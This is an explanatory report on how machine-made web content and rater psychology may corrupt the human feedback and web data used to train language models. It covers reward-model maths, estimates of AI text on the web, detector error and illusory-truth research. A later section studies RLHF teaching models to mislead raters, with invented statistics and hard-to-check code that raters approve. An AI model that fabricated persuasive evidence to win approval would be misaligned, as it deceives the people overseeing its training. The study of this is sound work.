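# How synthetic media affects the human feedback and web data used to train AI models

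## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what people have written, mostly on the public web, and from people's judgements of the models' own answers. Companies pay raters to make these judgements, which shape the finished product. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that a generative model made or substantially rewrote. It now appears on the websites that supply training text and in raters' everyday reading, so it could damage either source.

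### From web pages to a chatbot

Developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of data scraped mostly from the web, and then train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in the text. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic therefore includes some machine-made text on purpose, after cleaning and filtering. Other machine-made text comes in with the pages its web crawler collects.

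Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues text and is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still updated, compares a base model with a further-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

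Much of that further tuning rests on human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs. Finally, the team tuned the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

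### One label, from the screen to the reward model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a six-month-old baby can have honey, and a rater sees two answers. Answer A is to wait until the baby's first birthday, because honey can carry the spores that cause infant botulism. Answer B is longer and warmer, but it is wrong and includes a recipe for honey in warm water to soothe a cough.

Raters usually see a plain screen. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for 16 raters who compared long research reports. The screen showed the query at the top and the two candidates side by side under the neutral names "Report 1" and "Report 2". Raters had to pick one, since ties were not allowed, and explain their main reason in one to three sentences. The guidelines listed four dimensions to consider and deliberately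 left raters to decide how to weigh them.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that marks out of ten are inconsistent. Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids the problem that one person's seven is another person's five. Lambert also calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine outputs to rank, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per screen.

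The rater's judgement is reduced to a preference label, which records the prompt, the answer the rater chose as better and the answer they rejected. Some early projects asked raters for the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they also reduced the result to a binary choice before training the reward model. Standard training doesn't use raters' written reasons either, where there are any. So a rater who picked A because they knew about botulism and a rater who picked A because it was shorter leave identical records.

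The standard way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. Write rA and rB for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, the odds are four to one, and the gap rA − rB must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At 60%, the gap would be 0.41. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 0 and 1.39 give the same prediction as scores of 100 and 101.39.

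Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number. For each label, the training program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice. The loss, which training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the rater chose A. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If A is already ahead by 1.39, the loss is 0.22 and the label changes the scores only a little. If B is ahead by 1.39, the loss is 1.61 and the label raises A's score and lowers B's by much more. Training on one label alone would widen the gap indefinitely, but disagreement between raters limits it. If four raters in five choose A and the fifth chooses B, the average loss is lowest when A is ahead by exactly ln 4, or about 1.39.

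This procedure does not check whether answers are true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", in which the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using on the examples at hand. The score could therefore reflect accuracy or warmth, depending on which the raters went by. Even a careful rater's choice shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the others on the screen, and all of them may have been wrong.

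### From the reward model to the changed model

The language model now writes answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the score produces bad answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

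A reward model applies what it learns from one judgement to other answers. A rater who compares two answers about honey also helps set the scores of answers about cow's milk, cough syrup and perhaps anything else that reads like advice to a worried parent, even if nobody at the company ever reads them. Developers use reward models because people could never judge every output that training requires. But because the model generalises, a consistent mistake among raters could affect training out of proportion to its share of the labels.

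Training methods have grown more complicated since 2022. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, but the labels serve the same purpose. Language models now produce many of the labels that people once gave. A growing part of training uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and raters' beliefs play no role in that part. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the balance between human and machine labels in the latest models. Any estimate of how much bad human labels could damage a 2026 model is therefore very uncertain. The risk is probably greatest where no automatic check exists, as with advice, summaries, contested facts and tone.

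### Where synthetic media can get in

US Executive Order 14110 defines synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. This definition is broad enough to include a heavily edited photograph, even if no generative model was used to edit it. The narrower definition used above includes an article that a model rewrote entirely, but not a person's article with machine-corrected spelling.

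Neither definition mentions falsehood. A machine-made page on infant feeding may be perfectly accurate, and people wrote plenty of nonsense about honey before any of this. Nor is synthetic text foreign to RLHF, since the answers on the rater's screen are normally machine-made themselves. The trouble starts when synthetic media misleads the rater, replaces the rater, or enters the training data with nobody aware of what it is. There are five places where that can happen:

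1. The rater's beliefs. A rater who has spent months scrolling past machine-made parenting posts may arrive at work already convinced that honey is fine for babies, and choose B in good faith.
2. The rater's fact-checking. A more careful rater has no firm view, opens a search engine, and lands on three machine-made pages that agree with B and perhaps descend from the same source.
3. The rater's own use of a language model. A rater who works by the task pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's choice, or has it write the reason. The company pays for a human judgement and gets a machine's.
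4. The outputs that people choose to share. Ordinary users also give preferences, often without thinking of it as rating. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert describes how such companies train on the user's selection. People also post the outputs they like on the web, where a crawler may later collect them.
5. The scraped corpus. Machine-made pages enter the next model's pretraining data directly, with no rater involved. This is the setting for most worries about model collapse, a family of ways in which models get worse when developers train them on the output of earlier models.

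The last route is connected to the others because a reward model starts as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a tuned version of GPT-3, which had already been trained on a broad sample of the internet. A reward model may therefore contain preferences from that earlier text as well as from the preference data its makers collected. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the opposite idea, that the collected data is the only source, among the presumptions behind RLHF. If synthetic media changes the training corpus, it may change the automated judge as well as the model it judges, and careful raters would not necessarily correct this.

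### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about synthetic media and human feedback tend to conflate three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that the rater's environment is polluted, that the dataset is polluted, and that training has produced a model that pleases its raters.

An environment is polluted when raters live and work among misleading machine-made content. To show this, a researcher has to find out how much of what raters read is machine-made, and how much of that is false. A count of machine-made pages on the whole web is weak evidence, because people don't choose pages at random. A million spam pages that nobody visits matter less than one bad page at the top of the search results for "honey baby cough". Even a perfect measurement of raters' surroundings would not show whether any of their labels had changed.

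A dataset is polluted if its labels favour wrong answers, if a chatbot produced labels credited to a human rater, or if it contains machine-made documents that nobody meant to include. Evidence of pollution has to come from the data: labels on questions with known answers, logs of how raters worked, and samples of documents whose origin is certain. Showing that synthetic media caused the bad labels also requires a comparison in which similar raters judge the same pairs of answers, some with polluted search results and some with clean ones.

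Preference labels were unreliable to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording and context. This research began long before generative models, so inconsistent or mistaken labels are not by themselves evidence that synthetic media has affected them.

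Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. Training on those preferences rewards correct answers when the group can recognise them, but may otherwise reward whatever looks right. This could happen even if the web contained no machine-made pages, since raters might prefer an answer simply because it is longer and kinder. To test for this, researchers can take questions with known answers and measure, before and after RLHF, how often raters approve of the model's answers and how often the answers are correct. If approval rises but correctness does not, the model has become better at pleasing raters but not at the task.

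Showing that a polluted web leads to a worse model would require connecting all three links. The cleanest experiment would train two models from the same base, on the same prompts and with comparable raters, varying only whether the web the raters consulted was polluted. Without that experiment, the evidence has to come from links that different researchers measured separately, on different raters and models, and each connection between them is an inference.

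## How much of the web is machine-made

Web text rarely comes with a reliable label of its origin, so researchers estimate how much of it is machine-made by sampling pages and running a detector on them. Four measurements published in 2026 range from 10% to 50%, largely because they counted different things. All four are far below a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* attributed to a 2022 Europol report.

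### What each measurement counted

Three of the four use data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of public pages in roughly monthly snapshots. AI developers use the same archive for pretraining.

For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the text of 490,000 random English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots, through Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company Pangram. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35%.

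In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

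In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at pages new to the Internet Archive and classified 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took at most one page per website, so a ten-page hobby site counts as much as a newspaper with a million pages.

The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The machine-made share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

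| Measurement | Pages counted | Date | Detector output | Machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | Raw | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text, old and new | August 2026 | Corrected for errors | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive | Mid-2025 | Raw | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Raw, average of three | 50% |

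Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages, since the web still includes pages written before ChatGPT existed. The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues would be consistent if about 29% of pages dated from after ChatGPT's release, since 35% of 29% is 10%. This is only a rough check, because Pew Research Center found publication dates in the code of 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages are not a random subset.

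According to its methodology, 35% matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is weaker support than it looks, because one figure covers more than three and a half years of publishing and the other covers only pages that the Internet Archive first saved around the middle of 2025.

Graphite's number is higher partly because it covers articles, the kind of page companies most want to mass-produce. Articles bring in search traffic, and a person may charge hundreds of dollars to write one. The figure is weak evidence about shop listings, forums or government forms.

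### How detectors work and where they fail

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Open Pangram is a small language model trained to score a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-made).

Binoculars, the other detector that Visokay and colleagues used, needs no labelled examples. Language models write by picking likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Binoculars measures how improbable a text is according to one language model, then divides that by a baseline computed from a pair of models. A low ratio suggests a machine wrote the text, but some human text is also very predictable. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to classify whole websites and wrongly flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible, a text that is common in training data.

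Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of machine-made texts that it flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone, so a specificity of 99% means a false positive rate of 1%. Both depend heavily on the text:

- **Language.** On test sets, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-made English texts but only 36% of those in other languages.
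- **Page type.** On English pages from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, it wrongly flagged 4.5%. On pages mixing English with another language it wrongly flagged 28.5%, perhaps because of site templates. A newer commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so early machine text is an unlikely explanation.
- **Length.** Short texts give a detector little to work with. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-made texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens.
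- **Mixed authorship.** On texts that people wrote together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

The last difference is partly a disagreement about what to count. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit an article, which makes any line between human and machine writing somewhat arbitrary.

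Graphite reports much better accuracy, with each detector missing under 2% of machine-made articles on average. Its test was probably easier, because it used unedited articles that three recent models wrote from short summaries. Graphite says it did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked, and such articles may be common on the web.

Small error rates also matter more when machine-made text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are machine-made. A detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others will be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flags.

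### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged share combines the machine-made pages that a detector catches with the human pages that it mistakes for them:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 99% specificity flags 10% of pages as machine-made. If its sensitivity is 85%, the true share is 0.09 / 0.84, or about 11%. If its sensitivity is 45%, the same result implies a true share of 0.09 / 0.44, or about 20%. The correction can also lower the estimate, to about 7% if sensitivity is 85% and the false positive rate is 4.5%.

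Visokay and colleagues applied this logic in a larger statistical model, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They report a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the real uncertainty. Nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages, so a rise in flagged pages could mean either that machine-made text has spread or that the detector now makes more mistakes on human text. The main model lets the detectors' accuracy change once, after 2021. When the team let the false positive rate drift continuously in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, and the recent rise became a decline.

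Binoculars did little to decide between these explanations. In the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the 24% rests mostly on one detector. He and Govindan provide some independent support. They combined Binoculars scores over 15 pages of solid prose per site and found that 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They call this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. A large rise since 2022 is therefore well supported, but the acceleration since 2025 is less certain.

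The plateau Graphite found is another reason for caution about the acceleration, though both findings can be true. If half of new pages are machine-made but only a quarter of all pages are, new pages still raise the overall share. That rise should slow as the share approaches a half, unless sites publish faster or the machine-made share of other kinds of page catches up with that of articles.

### Why the same archive and detector gave 10% and 24%

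Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, only a month apart, but got different estimates of how much was machine-made. Language does not explain the gap, which widens when Visokay and colleagues count only English pages. The closest comparison is between their English-only estimate of 32.8% and Bestvater and colleagues' estimate of 10%.

The biggest known cause of the difference between the two estimates is which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and navigation pages, while Bestvater and colleagues had no such rule. About 58% of all archived pages met the 500-character minimum over the whole period. If English pages met it at the same rate, and the excluded pages contained no machine-made text, the 32.8% reported by Visokay and colleagues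 would fall to about 19% of all English pages.

The teams also gave the detector different text. Pew Research Center used all the body text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus, footers and similar text. Open Pangram's score reflects how much of a text seems machine-made, so leftover menu text probably lowers it.

The cut-offs also differed. Pew Research Center counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as machine-made, a threshold chosen to match a commercial version of the detector, and this flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' set-up flagged 4.5% of old English pages, which suggests that it flagged pages more readily, including some it should not have. They corrected for those mistakes, but Pew's stricter set-up may have missed more machine-made text, and nobody corrected for that.

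The correction probably matters less. With 99% specificity and 72% sensitivity, it raises Pew's 10% to just under 13%. The sampling shouldn't matter much either, because although Visokay and colleagues oversampled well-connected sites, they reweighted the results to represent all eligible pages.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all archived English pages. Pew's 10% is below this range, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range "brackets" it. Different cut-offs and leftover menu text could plausibly explain the difference, but someone would have to run both procedures on the same pages to find out.

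The higher figure is probably the better guide to training data, because developers also discard pages with little prose. The 10% figure is closer to the share of all English pages in the archive, including nearly empty ones, that show clear signs of AI.

### Where machine-made pages are

Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked domains contained machine-made text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked group has only a few hundred domains, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. Nine-tenths of all domains are in the lowest-ranked group, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain almost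 none of the gap.

Government and university sites have much less machine-made text, at an estimated 5.8% for .gov and 6.1% for .edu, compared with 29.5% for .com. Bestvater and colleagues found the same pattern at lower levels, with about 1% on .gov and .edu and about 9% on .com in 2026. Their .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, which could easily all be false alarms.

Search results are a better guide than the whole web to what raters see. In 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing. Of the resulting sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the questions had at least one such site in the top 20. Axios reports a similar figure for Google from Graphite, which found that 14% of ranking articles were AI-generated and that these tended to rank lower. So a rater who searches for a remedy for a baby's cough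 has a fair chance of finding a machine-written page, but people probably wrote most of the results.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

Machine-made pages would do less harm to raters' beliefs if they were as accurate as other pages. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual errors became more common as AI text spread. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. The team then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its share of AI text.

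The team found no fall in accuracy. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation (−0.19) was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). However, about three-quarters of the US adults the team surveyed agreed that they were running into more false information as AI content spread.

This is weak evidence that machine-made pages are harmless. Each checker handled five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A modest rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in samples that small. The test also compared months rather than machine-made and human pages. A claim counted as an error only if a checker found evidence against it, so an invented detail that nobody could trace would not count.

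The team found that machine-made pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. A rater who reads many of them may therefore see a narrower and more cheerful range of views, even if the pages are no less accurate.

### Images, audio, video and social media

There is no good web-wide estimate for images, audio or video. Dolezal and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that studies of these media across the whole web were still "urgently needed". Earlier research had looked at particular places, such as art forums on Reddit.

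Social media is mostly missing from the text figures too. Common Crawl can't reach content inside apps or behind logins, and Visokay and colleagues excluded short posts because detectors are unreliable on them. None of these studies measured the short videos and parenting groups where a rater might pick up ideas about honey.

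## How raters judge fluent but false answers

A rater may already believe, wrongly, that honey is safe for babies, or may come to believe it because the answer on the screen reads well. Psychologists studied both effects long before chatbots existed. They explain both mainly by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

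### Why easy and familiar claims seem true

*Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and some in yellow. Participants judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, but they judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true.

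This habit is partly reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is some evidence of coherence. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, and a clear font or a familiar claim produces the same feeling.

Psychologists call the second case the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and on average they rate the repeated ones as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they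 estimated the effect at g = 0.37 standard deviations of the ratings (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The effect varies widely around this average and depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a claim. It was 0.47 when participants only read or heard the statements, and 0.10 when they had to judge the truth of each one straight away. Scrolling through parenting posts is probably closer to just reading. But the effect for news headlines was only 0.17, and posts may be more like headlines than like the trivia used in most of these experiments.

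Repetition also increases belief in claims that people have reason to doubt. The climate experiment found this effect even among people who endorsed climate science. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) showed 296 Americans false trivia and conspiracy theories that earlier participants had found equally plausible. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), repetition raised the average rating of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 and of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91. Participants still thought most of the claims were false.

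Those participants saw each repeated claim once before rating it, but a reader may see a popular claim far more often. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as more true the more often they had seen them.

Repetition may make a claim more believable even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a claim word for word and repeating only its meaning, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from the latter. If this holds up, it matters for synthetic media, because a generative model can easily restate one claim in many ways. Dolezal and colleagues found greater similarity in meaning among machine-made pages, which is consistent with this concern. Familiarity with a subject alone seems to have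 much less effect. In *The evasive truth*, a small experiment, seeing only part of a statement beforehand did not reliably make the whole more believable. So a rater who has read a lot about babies and honey will not necessarily think the two go together.

A shift of 0.15 on a six-point scale will rarely overturn a firm belief, but it could change the judgment of a rater who is nearly undecided. Because the shift is in the same direction for everyone who has seen the same claim, hiring more raters would not average out the resulting error.

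### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters usually judge texts longer than trivia statements. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether style misleads them on these texts too. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, while a separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

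The researchers then added hidden instructions that made the models write either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

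Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Raters may reward confidence for its own sake, or they may simply find good answers more assertive. Another result suggests that raters' general impression of an answer affects how they judge particular points. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though its facts were the same and their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms.

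These were 2023 models, and the researchers who supplied the "expert" judgements had designed the experiment. Later work using different methods mostly supports the finding about style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so people use hedging well when it is informative.

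Tiredness may make the problem worse. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged several chatbots over three rounds. They often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks grew denser. The study is largely qualitative, and its tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, so its results can't separate the effects of fatigue from the effects of those changes.

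Whether raters learn from experience which kinds of answer to distrust may depend on whether they find out the correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

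Much rating work probably resembles the version without feedback, because a company that already knew the right answer would have less need to ask raters. But a rater reads a finished answer and doesn't usually argue with its author, so rating falls somewhere between the conversations and the one-line hints, such as "the correct answer is A", that Jones and colleagues tested. They found the conversations far more persuasive than the hints.

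People were also misled by an assistant that had previously been right. In the first experiment, 24 participants had four conversations with an assistant that was right every time, followed by one in which it argued for a falsehood. Their confidence moved towards the false answer by an average of 46 points on the study's scale, about as far as it moved for helpful assistants overall. People may therefore be especially likely to believe the occasional mistakes of a source that is usually right.

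Even specialists often miss errors in fluent text. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the test claims right. Four in five of those claims contained a deliberate error, so this figure mostly reflects how well the specialists caught mistakes and is weaker evidence of how they treated sound claims.

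### A model trained on approval

If raters miss errors in persuasive answers, RLHF could train a model to be persuasive even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct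 decisions.

The team trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

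The main measure was the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved as correct. The team calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
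| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters' false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the two versions of QuALITY, 71% and 76% of raters got worse, and on APPS 90% did. Laziness probably doesn't explain this, since raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

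Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One rater said they agreed with it because of statistics it had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

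### What a re-examination of the code found

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work later examined its code and reran part of the training. They found that the code cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model in training. The remaining text was usually too short to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

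A model in this position can earn a higher score by sounding right, but not by reading more carefully, because most of the story is missing and the reward model could not identify a correct reading anyway. In the rerun of the original set-up, the trained models had mostly stopped choosing between the answers and picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

The researchers then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy falls did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, and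 the choice of model or the reasoning step probably mattered too.

They repaired only one of the three set-ups. On APPS they found a milder fault, that about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the code's limit, but they did not rerun the training with a fix. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong.

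The original team replied that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that popular training software often cuts them short. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

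The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Raters do sometimes judge claims about documents they haven't read, but a model that answers questions about a story can normally read the story. The paper also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either limit. Its training results are best taken as evidence of what RLHF does when neither the model nor its judge can check the answer. Some real tasks may fit that description, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

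The measurements of the raters hold despite this criticism. Raters who had the full passage approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, whatever made those answers persuasive. But the study changed only the model, which was trained to please raters. It didn't expose the raters to false web pages or weeks of machine-made posts, so the 24.1-point rise doesn't directly measure the effect of such exposure.

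### Worse judgement or more suspicion

Synthetic media could make raters worse at telling true answers from false ones, or it could make them more suspicious of everything. Researchers have to measure approval of true and false answers separately to tell which has happened.

Suppose one rater approves 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones, while a more suspicious rater approves 70% and 10%. Both raters have a 60-point gap between the two approval rates, and if half the answers are true, both make mistakes 20% of the time. They are equally good at telling true answers from false ones and differ only in how readily they approve. A rater who approves 90% of true answers and 50% of false ones is worse at telling them apart, with a gap of 40 points and an error rate of 30%.

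Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with radar operators, gives a more general measure. It assumes that each answer produces an impression of truth that varies along a bell curve, with a higher average for true answers. The rater approves whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of true answers approved) − z(share of false answers approved)

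where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first rater, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.81. The suspicious rater's d′ is also 1.81, and the third rater's is 1.28.

The distinction matters for RLHF because raters usually choose between two answers, and a rater who has become equally suspicious of both can still pick the better one. Under the same assumptions, and if the raters care only about truth, the first two raters would choose a true answer over a false one about 90% of the time and the third about 82%. A general rise in suspicion therefore does little harm to comparisons. It does more harm when raters approve or reject single answers, or when they suspect some kinds of answer more than others.

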